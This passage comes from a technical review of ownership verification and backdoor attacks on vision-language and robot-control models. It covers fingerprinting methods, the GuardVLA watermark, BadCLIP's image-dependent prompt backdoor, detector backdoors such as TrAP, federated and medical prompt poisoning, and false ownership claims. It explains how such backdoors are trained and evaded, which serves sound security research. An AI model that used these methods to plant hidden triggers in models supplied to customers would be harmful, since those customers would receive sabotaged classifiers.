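However, a match means something different for each method. In PLA, the model must output a specific, improbable phrase, while in SIF its $z$-score must exceed a threshold. Zhao and colleagues set this threshold separately for each picture, at the highest score among several unrelated models. They say that this guarantees zero false positives, but that holds only for the models used to set the threshold. Suppose they used four, and a fifth unrelated model is as likely as any of them to have the top score on a given picture. It would then exceed the threshold on 20% of pictures, which is uncomfortably close to the 31% for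 LlavaMix. The paper's zero matches on unrelated models are reassuring only if those models weren't used to set the thresholds. Setting them with a few dozen models would largely solve the problem.

Ordinary image processing also weakens SIF. Saving the pictures as JPEG files at quality 85 cut its rate on LLaVA-1.5 to 18%, and resizing them cut it to 23%. PLA's rate fell to zero in both cases. A thief could recompress every incoming picture with almost no effect on her honest customers. It seems about right to use SIF as a first screening, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, and to follow it with harder evidence such as training logs and computing bills.

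### Comparing models without a trigger

An owner who can inspect a suspect model's internals doesn't need a trigger. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) compare models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each other token. Their method, AttnPrint, uses the weights from the question's words to the parts of the picture.

The owner gives both models the same picture and question. For each word, she treats the row of attention weights across the picture as a signal, applies a Fourier transform and keeps the lowest fifth of the frequencies, because fine-tuning and compression mostly disturb the high ones. Writing $\hat A_{l,h}[i,n]$ for the smoothed attention from word $i$ to picture part $n$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, she reduces each layer to a single number,

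$$e_l=\frac{1}{T_lH_l}\sum_{i=1}^{T_l}\sum_{h=1}^{H_l}\sum_{n}\big|\hat A_{l,h}[i,n]\big|^2 ,$$

where $T_l$ and $H_l$ count the words and heads. A model's fingerprint is its list of these numbers. Since pruning can remove layers, an algorithm first pairs up the layers of the two models with the most similar values, and the correlation between the paired lists is the similarity score. This pairing ignores the order of the layers, which tends to make even unrelated models look somewhat alike.

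In practice it seems to do little harm. The experiments covered 154 model instances from 19 architectures: 75 public checkpoints, 15 pruned models and 64 distilled ones, meaning models trained on another model's answers. With the threshold set so that 1% of independent models would be falsely accused, AttnPrint recognised 96% of modified copies. HuRef, a comparison of weights designed for text models, recognised 86%, and the best of three black-box methods 34%. (None of the three used trigger pictures.)

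InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B are separate products built around the same language model. HuRef gives them a similarity of 0.98, which would suggest theft, while AttnPrint gives 0.43. Any ownership test for vision-language models has to distinguish shared components from theft, since so many of these models are built from the same few public components.

Distilled models defeat AttnPrint's white-box rivals, all of which did no better than guessing. For these, Huang and colleagues offer DistillTrace, which needs only text from the suspect. The owner's model reads the suspect's answers and computes how probable it finds each token, converts the probability $p$ to log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and averages. She does the same for answers from a few reference models, independent models that got the same questions. If $\bar L(y)$ is the average for answer $y$, the quantity of interest for question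 $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=\bar L\big(y^{(i)}_{\text{suspect}}\big)-\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\bar L\big(y^{(i)}_{\text{ref},j}\big).$$

Subtracting the reference scores removes the effect of easy questions, which every model answers predictably. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the differences tend to be positive, as they should be if the suspect model learned from the owner's model.

DistillTrace caught 33% of distilled models at a false-accusation rate of 1%, using four reference models and 200 questions that cost about 57 cents in total. The detection rate fell to 10% when the suspect model's operator changed how the model samples its words. Because the test misses most distilled models, a negative result doesn't show that a model wasn't distilled, though a positive result is worth following up. The questions also have to resemble those the thief used for distillation, which the owner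 can only guess.

### A hidden message in a robot's training pictures

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, are hard to tell apart by their outputs. At each step, such a model returns seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. Two good models told to pick up a bowl will reach for it in much the same way. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared responses to a set of test inputs and found a similarity of 0.9979 between a protected model and an unrelated one, and 0.9989 between the protected model and its own fine-tuned copy. That gap is too small for a threshold to be useful. An ordinary ownership trigger is also a bad idea, because it makes the robot arm move wrongly, which can injure someone.

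Their method, GuardVLA, starts by marking the owner's training pictures. A ready-made steganography network, which hides data in images through faint changes, writes the six-bit message 010101 into every picture. The owner then trains the controller on the marked pictures,

$$\min_{\theta_w}\;\mathbb E_{(x,i,a)}\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(M_w(x+\delta_s,\,i;\theta_w),\,a\big)\Big],\qquad \delta_s=E(m_s,x),$$

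where $x$ is the original picture, $i$ the instruction, $E$ the steganography network and $m_s$ the secret message. The action $a$ is the correct one from the original dataset.

For comparison, she also trains a clean model $M_c$ and a noise model $M_r$ in the same way. She trains $M_c$ on the original pictures and $M_r$ on pictures that carry random messages other than the secret one, so that the detector can't just react to any hidden message.

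The detector consists of two new parts. In a normal controller, a projector translates image features into tokens for the language model, and an output head turns the language model's result into a movement. The owner trains a replacement for each: a trigger projector $P_t$ and a classifier head $H_c$ that outputs the probability that a model carries her watermark. All three models process the same pictures through the same trigger projector, which gives tokens $v_w$, $v_c$ and $v_r$ for the watermarked, clean and noise models. The triplet loss

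$$\mathcal L_{\text{tri}}=\big[d(v_c,v_r)-d(v_c,v_w)+0.5\big]_+$$

pulls the clean and noise tokens together and pushes the watermarked ones away. Here $d$ is the distance after scaling the tokens to length one, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values by zero. If clean and noise lie 0.2 apart and clean and watermarked 0.4 apart, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the second distance exceeds the first by 0.5. The classification loss

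$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_c)-\log(1-p_r)$$

is the usual one for yes-or-no predictions, binary cross-entropy. The head's outputs for the three models are $p_w$, $p_c$ and $p_r$, and the loss teaches it to output 1 for the watermarked model and 0 for the other two. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. (The paper's formula puts the weighting factor on the triplet loss and its appendix on the classification loss. The reported effects of varying the factor fit the appendix.)

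To test a suspect model, the verifier first runs it normally and checks that it still performs its tasks, because results from a broken model are not evidence of ownership. She then swaps in the trigger projector and the classifier head, runs the tasks again, and averages the head's output to get the detection confidence.

### A trace of training

Sun and colleagues call GuardVLA a backdoor watermark, but its equations don't describe one. Training pairs each picture containing the hidden message with the correct action, so the model never learns a special response to the message. A robot that encountered the message in use should act exactly as it would without it. In the formulas, detector training uses ordinary pictures without the message, and so does the verification procedure.

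The classifier head must therefore be detecting a side effect of training on faintly altered pictures, which leaves the model's internal features slightly different from what they would have been. The owner's projector amplifies this difference until the head can detect it. GuardVLA isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because its chosen response, a probability near 1, comes from a part that the owner keeps private, and its "trigger" is a component swap that no camera picture can cause. This is an advantage for a robot, since the watermark gives an attacker no input that would make the arm misbehave.

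It is unclear exactly what the head recognises. It learns from one watermarked, one clean and one noise model, and any two training runs differ in many accidental ways besides the message. This doesn't matter to an owner who only wants to identify copies of this one model, because the copies share those accidental differences. But the secret message might contribute less to recognition than it appears to. To measure its contribution, one could train a second model on the same message from a different starting point and check whether the head still responds.

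Some of the trace must be in the image encoder. The triplet loss compares tokens before they reach the language model, and all three models use the same trigger projector. If their image encoders were also identical, their tokens would be identical and the loss would stay at 0.5. A thief could try restoring the public, unmarked encoder and fine-tuning briefly to repair the damage. Sun and colleagues didn't test this attack.

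### Results on three controllers

The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. They covered four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 attempts per task. Each table cell gives the task success rate followed by the detection confidence, both in per cent. The clean models are officially released checkpoints. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the owner slightly warps the training images in a secret pattern instead of hiding a message in them. The paper gives one confidence value for this model across all four suites.

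| Controller | Suite | Clean model | Watermarked model | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 99.6 / 0.01 | 96.8 / 100.00 | 95.8 / 0.13 |
| | Goal | 96.6 / 0.00 | 96.2 / 99.72 | 97.0 / 0.00 |
| | Object | 98.2 / 0.60 | 99.4 / 100.00 | 98.6 / 0.02 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 94.4 / 0.00 | 91.8 / 99.99 | 91.6 / 0.01 |
| VLA-Adapter | Spatial | 95.2 / 0.12 | 95.4 / 99.94 | 96.2 / 0.11 |
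| | Goal | 97.2 / 0.50 | 96.8 / 99.85 | 96.6 / 0.42 |
| | Object | 98.6 / 0.04 | 98.4 / 100.00 | 98.2 / 0.00 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 89.8 / 0.01 | 93.4 / 99.90 | 82.0 / 0.03 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Spatial | 97.4 | 99.0 | 89.8 |
| | Goal | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| | Object | 98.4 | 98.2 | 97.2 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| | All four (confidence only) | 0.03 | 99.85 | 0.01 |

The separation could hardly be wider. The lowest confidence for a watermarked model is 99.72% and the highest for any other is 0.60%. (The paper's text gives slightly better limits, 99.9% and 0.1%, than its own table supports.)

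The effect on task success is harder to judge. Watermarked models score between 2.8 points below and 3.6 points above the clean checkpoint. With 500 attempts per figure, chance alone can produce differences of two or three points. The loss on OpenVLA-OFT's Spatial suite, from 99.6% to 96.8%, is probably real but small. The noise models, which were trained on pictures with equally faint changes, are more worrying. One scores 82.0% against the clean model's 89.8%, and another scores 89.8% against 97.4%. Random messages may disrupt training more than a constant one does, or these runs may have been unlucky.

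The detection threshold, like SIF's, rests on thin evidence. Sun and colleagues derive it from thousands of scores, but these all come from one clean and one noise model, so we can infer little from them about someone else's controller. The gap is wide enough that this may not matter, but testing a dozen independently trained controllers would be more convincing than any formula.

### Attempts to remove the mark

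A thief will at least fine-tune the model, and may also compress it or try to erase the watermark. The results in the last three rows below start from a watermarked OpenVLA-OFT with a task success rate of 96.8%.

| Change to the watermarked model | Task success | Detection confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from LIBERO-10 to Spatial | about 99% | close to 100% |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked pictures, one camera view instead of two | 85–87% | close to 100% |
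| INT4 quantisation (weights stored in 4 bits) | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Distillation | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning against the detector | 86.6% | 100.0% |

The fine-tuning results are good evidence, because most unauthorised users would fine-tune the model. The distillation result is much weaker evidence. The student started as a copy of the watermarked model and trained for only 400 steps, so it inherited the trace through its weights. Distilling into a fresh model, as in Huang and colleagues' 64 cases, might well not transfer the trace.

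Fine-tuning against the detector was also a weak attack. The attacker had the advantage of the owner's projector and classifier head, but training weighted the goal of fooling them at 0.01, against 1 for doing the task well. Sun and colleagues conclude from the lower success rates that the watermark is hard to remove without damaging the model. The figures don't show that trade-off, because the success rate fell while the confidence didn't change. A weight of 0.1 or 1 would have given a better idea of how much removing the watermark damages the model.

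The paper also offers a proof that the mark persists. If no gradient is longer than $G$ and the learning rates add up to at most $S$, fine-tuning can move the weights by at most $GS$. If the detector's score changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of movement, and watermarked models start with a lead of $\Delta$ over the others, the mark survives as long as

$$L_s\,G\,S<\Delta/2 .$$

The inequality is true but doesn't help much, because nobody has measured $L_s$, $G$ or $\Delta$ for these models. It mainly implies that light fine-tuning is safer for the mark than heavy fine-tuning.

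### What access the verifier needs

GuardVLA requires access to the suspect model's internals. The verifier has to run the suspect's image encoder, pass its features through her own projector, feed the resulting tokens into the suspect's language model and pass the internal result to her classifier head. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could offer the encoder and language model as separate services without handing over the weights. The check is therefore somewhere between white-box and black-box, and they describe its use as authorised auditing. A suspect with something to hide would agree to it only if a court or contract required it.

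A variant of GuardVLA replaces the classifier head with a second action head, so that a watermarked controller moves its arm along a distinctive path while clean and noise models move normally. This result is easier to show to a judge, but the method still requires swapping parts inside the suspect model.

Preparation also takes a lot of compute, because the owner has to train three models (clean, watermarked and noise) instead of one. Each takes about 227 GPU hours in the paper's breakdown. The detector adds only 14 minutes.

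Other researchers want to verify ownership without inside access. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) assumes the owner can record only the commands that reach the robot's motors. It covers the kind of controller discussed here and also world-action models, which predict how the scene will change and then compute the movement needed to produce that change. An owner could run such a check on a rented robot without the provider's help, but the evidence would have to be in the robot's movements, and GuardVLA is designed to keep evidence out of them.

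## How can one image trigger change both the image and the text side of a model?

A CLIP classifier normally runs its class descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", through the text encoder once, stores the resulting features and compares every later picture with them. The text features also stay the same with an ordinary soft prompt, because its vectors are fixed after training. In both cases, a trigger in a picture can change the picture's features but not the text features.

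In BadCLIP, the attack by Bai and colleagues, one trigger changes both the image and text sides of the model. The trigger is a faint pattern added to the image, and the typed text contains nothing unusual. The pattern affects the text side because the model computes its prompt from the image.

### A prompt computed from the picture

Prompts that depend on the picture were originally developed to improve performance on new classes, not to plant backdoors. Fixed soft prompts work well on the classes in their training data but often badly on new ones. Zhou and colleagues, who had earlier brought soft prompts to CLIP, reduced this problem with CoCoOp, which uses a small network to compute a slightly different prompt for each picture.

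BadCLIP uses the same kind of network, $h_\theta$. It takes the features of picture $x$ from the image encoder and outputs context vectors, which go in front of each class name $c_i$. With $f$ and $g$ as the image and text encoders, the predicted probability of class $i$ is

$$\tilde p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(\{h_\theta(x),c_i\}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(\{h_\theta(x),c_j\}))/\tau\big)} .$$

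This is CLIP's usual formula, except that both inputs to the cosine similarity now depend on $x$. All $K$ class names share the same context vectors, so a trigger changes the text features of every class. The attack succeeds if the target class's text features end up closest to the triggered image's features.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb E_{x}\big[-\log\tilde p(y=t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[-\log\tilde p(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

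The first part rewards the model for assigning triggered pictures to the target class $t$, and the second rewards it for classifying clean pictures correctly. The trigger $\delta$ is the same pattern for all pictures. In the main experiments it changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, a quarter of the limit that PLA and SIF use for their ownership triggers.

Only $\delta$ and the small network's parameters $\theta$ change in training. Both encoders keep their original weights, so a customer who compares them with OpenAI's published files will find no difference. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes the attack as injecting a trigger into both encoders, which is easy to misread. The trigger goes into the picture, and what changes in the encoders is their output. (A separate attack by Liang and colleagues, also named BadCLIP, does alter the model's own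 weights.)

Moving the text features helps the attack, as a small example shows. Suppose a picture of a dog has similarity 0.28 to the dog description and 0.25 to the cat description, and the attacker wants CLIP to choose "cat". If the trigger moves only the image features and raises the cat similarity to 0.26, CLIP still rates dog about 7 times as likely as cat at a temperature of 0.01. If the new prompt then raises the cat similarity to 0.31, CLIP rates cat about 20 times as likely as dog.

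### Success on new classes and new datasets

Bai and colleagues tested the attack on 11 datasets, including general photographs, pets, cars, food, textures and satellite pictures. They split each dataset's classes into a "seen" half and an "unseen" half, and trained on 16 labelled pictures per seen class. The table gives averages in per cent for both halves. The last row shows a version of the attack with a fixed prompt.

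| Prompt | Clean accuracy, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | Attack success, seen | Attack success, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.34 | 74.22 | – | – |
| Fixed soft prompt | 82.69 | 63.22 | – | – |
| Image-dependent prompt (CoCoOp) | 80.47 | 71.69 | – | – |
| BadCLIP | 79.55 | 69.86 | 99.52 | 99.02 |
| Backdoored fixed prompt | 76.19 | 62.73 | 95.31 | 2.21 |

The backdoor lowers average clean accuracy by one or two points compared with CoCoOp. Some losses are larger, such as a fall from 97.7% to 84.0% on unseen breeds of cats and dogs. When Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, repeated the attack on ten of the datasets, accuracy on those breeds fell by only about four points, and the attack's average success rate was 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones. A customer would struggle to notice such losses because she has no clean version of the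 model to compare against.

The trigger, trained on ImageNet alone, also succeeded on 100% of pictures in nine of ten other datasets and on 99.77% in the tenth, a collection of textures. Bai and colleagues kept the first ImageNet class, a fish called the tench, as the target in these tests, so the model had "tench" among its options even when it was classifying aircraft. Few real customers would include that option. The attacker therefore doesn't need the customer's pictures, but she does have to guess a class that the customer will use.

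Earlier attacks on CLIP needed far more data than BadCLIP. BadEncoder, which retrains the image encoder, reached 99.96% on STL10, a set of small photographs, with 50,000 extra pictures, but only 17.39% with 1,000. BadCLIP reached 98.57% with only the 16 labelled pictures per class that both methods used.

### Why a fixed prompt fails on new classes

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the image-dependent prompt matters. Bai and colleagues replaced the network with ordinary learned vectors and kept the other settings the same. Attack success hardly fell on seen classes but dropped to 2.21% on unseen ones, no better than random guessing.

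With a fixed prompt, training can adjust the text features of the seen classes so that triggered images are closest to the target class. A new class name adds text features that training never adjusted, and the trigger's small shift in the image features isn't enough to keep the image closest to the target. With an image-dependent prompt, the trigger also changes the context in front of the new class names.

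The comparison is imperfect because the network also has more trainable parameters than the four vectors that replaced it. But extra capacity seems unlikely to explain a 97-point gap on unseen classes when the gap on seen classes is only four points.

A backdoored fixed prompt is still a danger to the many customers who will never add a class, such as a hospital that sorts X-rays into the same few diagnoses every day. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) backdoored fixed prompts for four medical versions of CLIP, which classify chest X-rays and tissue samples. They used noise of up to 8 brightness levels and a small patch in the corner, and trained on 32 pictures per class. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest success rate was 82%.

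### How a small image shift grows

To separate the contributions of the two sides, Bai and colleagues varied each encoder's input independently. The image encoder received either the clean or the triggered picture, and the text encoder received the target's name with a prompt computed from one of the two. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two outputs in all four combinations. Average similarity was highest when both sides used the triggered picture, so the text shift adds to the effect of the image shift.

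This test covers only the target's description. CLIP's decision depends on how much closer that description is to the image than the other descriptions are, and those move too. Measuring their similarities in the same way would show whether the trigger mainly pulls the target's description closer or pushes the others away.

Bai and colleagues also plotted the image features with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto two dimensions. In backdoored image-only classifiers, images with the trigger typically form one cluster. In BadCLIP, they stayed separated by their true classes, which the researchers take as indirect evidence that much of the backdoor's effect comes from the text side. But Khan, Nawaz and colleagues also found no single target cluster, even though their prompts were fixed and the trigger could not change their text features. A missing cluster therefore shows that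 the position of the text features matters, but not that the trigger moves them.

Jindal and colleagues examined the small network's output vectors. The image features of clean and triggered pictures largely overlapped, but the network's outputs for triggered pictures formed one tight cluster. The text features then moved a long way, whereas in a clean model a slight change to the picture hardly moved them. In the backdoored model, the network therefore turns a small shift in the image features into a large one in the text features.

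This also explains why the trigger works on new classes. The network gives nearly the same output for every triggered image, whatever the image shows, so it doesn't need to have seen that class in training.

If the network amplifies a signal, weaker signals should produce weaker attacks. Jindal and colleagues combined three other triggers with the same kind of network, and the results fit this prediction. The table shows average attack success, in per cent, over ten datasets.

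| Trigger | Change to the picture | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.04 | 96.70 |
| Blended | Visible pattern over the whole picture | 99.73 | 97.65 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole picture | 92.52 | 81.64 |
| SIBA | Faint changes to about 3% of the pixels | 66.30 | 52.18 |

SIBA is the weakest because it changes so few pixels that the network has too little to react to. Its results range from 13% on unseen aircraft models to 92% on unseen flowers. Blended uses a pattern that is fixed in advance rather than optimised together with the model, and it still works on almost all unseen classes. A trigger therefore doesn't have to be optimised to work on new classes, although Blended has the advantage of being at least ten times as strong as BadCLIP's noise.

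### Can overlapping features still be told apart?

A finding in *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) seems to contradict the overlap. A similar t-SNE map for a BadCLIP-style attack showed a clear divide between clean and triggered pictures, and a small classifier learned to recognise triggered pictures from their image features.

The two findings are compatible. BadCLIP's network receives nothing except the image features, so if it responds differently to triggered pictures, those features must differ in some consistent way. The difference can be tiny in each number and still be easy to detect across all of them. Suppose that a picture has 512 independent features, each varying by one standard deviation between pictures, and that the trigger shifts each by 0.2. In any single feature, clean and triggered pictures would overlap almost completely. Added up along the direction of the shift,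 the difference is

$$0.2\times\sqrt{512}\approx 4.5$$

standard deviations, enough to classify about 99% of pictures correctly. Real features aren't independent, but the same principle applies. A t-SNE map squeezes hundreds of dimensions into two, and may show or hide such a shift depending on the data and settings.

The image features therefore contain evidence of the trigger, even if a plot doesn't show it. A defender can find that evidence more easily with examples of triggered images to learn from, but a customer who has just received a model doesn't have any.

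### Triggers in object detectors

An open-vocabulary object detector takes a picture and a list of object names, and draws a box around each matching object. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2025) extended the trigger-aware prompt to two such detectors, Grounding DINO and GLIP. Their attack, TrAP, stamps a visible patch, one tenth of the object's height and width, on the middle of the object to make the detector either misname the object or miss it.

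For Grounding DINO, TrAP adds learned vectors on both the image and text sides. Some go into each layer of the image encoder, and others go in front of each object name. A small network also computes a vector from the image and adds it to the text prompt, as in BadCLIP. The original weights stay frozen. The table shows the percentage of triggered objects that got the attacker's chosen name. The text-only version includes the vector computed from the image.

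| Dataset | Text prompts only | Image prompts only | TrAP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 8 | 64 | 79 |
| Aquarium | 7 | 82 | 88 |
| Aerial drone | 28 | 63 | 83 |
| Shellfish | 15 | 45 | 75 |
| Thermal | 33 | 26 | 92 |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The combination is best or joint best on every dataset, though the Mushrooms result is weak evidence because that dataset has only five validation pictures. The text-only version does surprisingly badly, given that a similar design succeeds on 99% of pictures in CLIP. This is probably because the patch covers only about 1% of one object, so like SIBA it gives the network little to amplify. The prompt also applies to the whole picture, whereas the attacker wants to rename only the objects with a patch.

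Removing the small network from TrAP lowered success on Vehicles from 79% to 73%. Image prompts alone reached 64%, so a fixed text prompt appears to add nine points and the trigger-aware part another six. Most of the success in this detector comes from the image side. The text side matters even less on GLIP, where image prompts alone reached 90% on Vehicles and the combination reached 89%.

The results for making objects disappear are harder to interpret because nearly every method scored 100%, including the text-only one, for which the trigger did nothing. The measure counts a triggered object as vanished if the detector doesn't find it with a confidence above 0.5, so a detector that is never that confident about buses scores 100% with or without a trigger.

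Raj and Arora point out this problem and also report average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds objects over a range of confidence thresholds. On Vehicles, the text-only version scored 78.6 for the target class both with and without the patch. The patch lowered TrAP's score from 83.5 to 6.8, but it lowered the score for image prompts alone from 84.5 to 3.9, so the text side doesn't help here. An attack counts as successful by the paper's criterion if precision falls by at least half and clean precision beats the untuned model's. TrAP met this criterion on five of the six datasets, and image prompts alone met it on four.

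Users can also try an easy defence on the text side, which is to reword the class names. When Raj and Arora replaced the target name "Bus" with "Buses", the attack's success rate at renaming objects fell from 79% to 71%. "Omnibus" reduced it to 49%, and "A Bus" to 4%, while the detector's overall precision on clean pictures fell by only two points. They suspect that the prompt had overfitted to the exact word, and that an attacker could avoid this by training on several wordings. Until attackers do so, rewording is worth trying. It would be useful to test it against BadCLIP too, where the target's name is equally fixed.

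### Who is exposed

Customers who pay someone else to tune a prompt are the most exposed. They send a provider a few labelled pictures and receive a model that does well on their own tests. The provider needs only CLIP's weights, which are public, and very little data. With a single labelled picture per class, BadCLIP still reached 98% on cars and 88% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects. The provider could use the same technique to add an ownership trigger if the customer or the model's owner asked for it.

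The attacker must also be able to put the trigger into pictures later. BadCLIP's trigger is very faint noise across the whole picture, so it suits an attacker who uploads image files better than one who stands in front of a camera. A patch like TrAP's could in principle be a sticker on a vehicle, although Raj and Arora added theirs digitally.

People who download prompts from public repositories face a similar risk, and they can't rely on switching models to disable a backdoor. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues moved backdoored prompts and their triggers between medical models without retraining. Attacks moved from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP had a success rate within ten percentage points of an attack trained directly on BioMedCLIP, but attacks moved in the other direction were considerably weaker.

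When organisations train a prompt together, malicious participants can plant a backdoor in the shared prompt. In federated prompt learning, each participant tunes the prompt on its own images and a server averages the results. Khan, Chandio and Anwar had a quarter of the participants run a BadCLIP-style attack, each with its own trigger. The success rate ranged from 16.3% on pets to 93.9% on aircraft. The attack was far less reliable than the centralised version because the honest participants' updates dilute the malicious ones. When at least half of the participants were malicious, the success rate exceeded 80% on most datasets. *BadPromptFL* (2025) presents another attack on federated prompt learning.

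A customer who suspects her prompt contains a backdoor can try to repair it. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues train a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images while pushing its text features away from those of the suspect prompt. On COVID X-rays with MedCLIP, this cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% and slightly improved accuracy. On tissue samples with QuiltNet, the rate fell only from 95.5% to 66.6%, even though the new prompt classified 96.2% of clean samples correctly.

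The remaining 66.6% is hard to attribute to the prompt, which was never trained on triggered pictures with the attacker's label. Most likely the noise itself pushes the frozen encoder's features towards the target class, as a universal adversarial patch does. If so, the trigger relies partly on what training implanted in the original prompt and partly on a weakness the encoder already had, and replacing the prompt removes only the implanted part. Testing the same trigger on a prompt trained only on clean pictures would settle the question, but the paper gives no attack success rate for such a prompt.

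## What risks does an ownership trigger itself create?

An owner who trains a trigger into her model puts a backdoor into every copy, including those used by honest customers. Anyone who learns the trigger can make these copies fail. Ownership triggers also create a legal risk, because a dishonest claimant can prepare trigger images that work on other people's models and then accuse their developers of theft.

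In *SWAP*, Yang, Sun and colleagues examined both risks for CLIP soft prompts. They assumed that the suspect prompt runs behind a paid service, so the verifier can only send images and class names and read the returned probabilities.

### Forced errors

Yang and colleagues first built an ordinary backdoor watermark for soft prompts, called BWAP. The owner adds a made-up class, "Target", and tunes the prompt so that normal pictures keep their correct labels while triggered pictures are classified as "Target". To check a suspect, the verifier compares the probability of "Target" on triggered and normal pictures with a t-test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference between two averages. BWAP can use the trigger of any standard attack, such as BadNets' patch or WaNet's slight warping.

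The harm measure comes from Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*. It counts how many more errors the watermarked model $\hat f$ makes on the $N$ verification pictures $\hat x_i$ than an independent model $f$ does:

$$\hat H=\frac1N\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb I\big[\hat f(\hat x_i)\neq y_i\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb I\big[f(\hat x_i)\neq y_i\big]\right).$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label, and $\mathbb I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 means that the watermark adds no errors.

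Yang and colleagues also tested BadCLIP as a watermark. In this attack, the prompt depends on the picture. The table gives each watermark's success rate in per cent, followed by its harm score. All four watermarks use CoCoOp, the only tuning method in the study that works with BadCLIP.

| Watermark | ImageNet | Caltech101 | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (trigger-aware prompt) | 99.90 / 0.70 | 99.20 / 0.93 | 99.20 / 0.95 |
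| BWAP with BadNets' patch | 98.60 / 0.69 | 97.20 / 0.91 | 99.00 / 0.97 |
| BWAP with WaNet's warping | 99.60 / 0.70 | 97.90 / 0.92 | 98.90 / 0.97 |
| BWAP with Grond, a stealthier attack | 99.32 / 0.70 | 98.41 / 0.92 | 98.95 / 0.97 |

These triggers work very well as ownership proofs, with BadCLIP reaching a p-value of about $10^{-80}$ on ImageNet. But they also do about as much harm as they can. The ImageNet scores look milder only because an independent prompt already misclassifies about 30% of the images, so the trigger can cause new errors only on the remaining 70%.

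The owner can't easily keep such a trigger secret either. To test a suspect, she has to send triggered pictures to the suspect's service, and its operator can save them. The operator could then use the trigger against the owner's customers, whose prompts contain the same backdoor.

BWAP's scores may overstate the danger in everyday use, because the tests always included "Target" among the possible labels. A service that sorts pictures into dogs, cats and cars can't return "Target", and Yang and colleagues don't report how often the trigger would cause some other error in such a service. BadCLIP's target is a real class from the training data, so its trigger is dangerous wherever a customer uses that class. Yang and colleagues add that naming this class in a dispute reveals something about the owner's private data.

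Guo and colleagues argue that no backdoor watermark can be harmless, because it proves ownership by making the model misclassify easy pictures. Their alternative for datasets alters some training pictures so that a model trained on them correctly classifies a strange-looking style of picture that other models get wrong. Someone who learns the secret of this watermark can only use it to make the model more accurate.

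### Attacks that don't fit into a prompt

Attacks designed for the whole CLIP model mostly failed as prompt watermarks. Yang and colleagues adapted three of them to MaPLe, a method that tunes both image and text prompts, and tested them on Caltech101. BadEncoder and mmPoison had an attack success rate of 0%, and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, a different attack from the trigger-aware BadCLIP, reached 7.42%. BadEncoder also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.29%.

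Yang and colleagues give two reasons why the attacks failed. A soft prompt usually has less than 0.1% as many parameters as CLIP, and a backdoor has to work against the main task, which they say takes many parameter changes and a lot of data. Their own results don't fit this explanation well, because BWAP also makes the model misclassify pictures, uses prompts of the same size, and almost always succeeds. The training method probably matters more than the prompt's size. BWAP directly trains the prompt to make the model classify triggered pictures as the target, whereas the failed attacks rely on poisoned data or on changing an encoder that is now frozen.

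The harm scores of these failed attacks are also unreliable. With CoCoOp on ImageNet, BadEncoder left the classifier with an accuracy of about 4%, yet its harm score is −0.25, which would mean that the classifier made fewer mistakes than an intact one. This score would make sense if the calculation counted only pictures assigned to the target class as errors. Counting errors this way would barely affect the scores of the successful backdoors in the table, because nearly all their triggered pictures are assigned to the target class.

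### False claims with adversarial images

A dishonest claimant can make an innocent model pass an ownership test by using adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Such images often fool other classifiers too, including ones trained separately on different data. If the claimant registers a set of them as her trigger images, an innocent model may give the answers she claims to have planted.

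In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this attack as hard as they could for the claimant. She has to register her images before the innocent model exists, so she can't study that model. She trains her own model and a few others on similar data, then changes each of 100 pictures by at most 16 brightness levels per pixel until all her models tend to misclassify it. Their wrong answers become the labels of her trigger set.

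The table shows how often innocent models gave these answers, compared with two thresholds for the trigger-set scheme of Adi and colleagues. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among copies extracted from a watermarked model. The middle threshold averages the match rates of such copies and of independent models. All figures are percentages.

| Innocent model | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Match rate |
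|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| ImageNet classifier with ten classes | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
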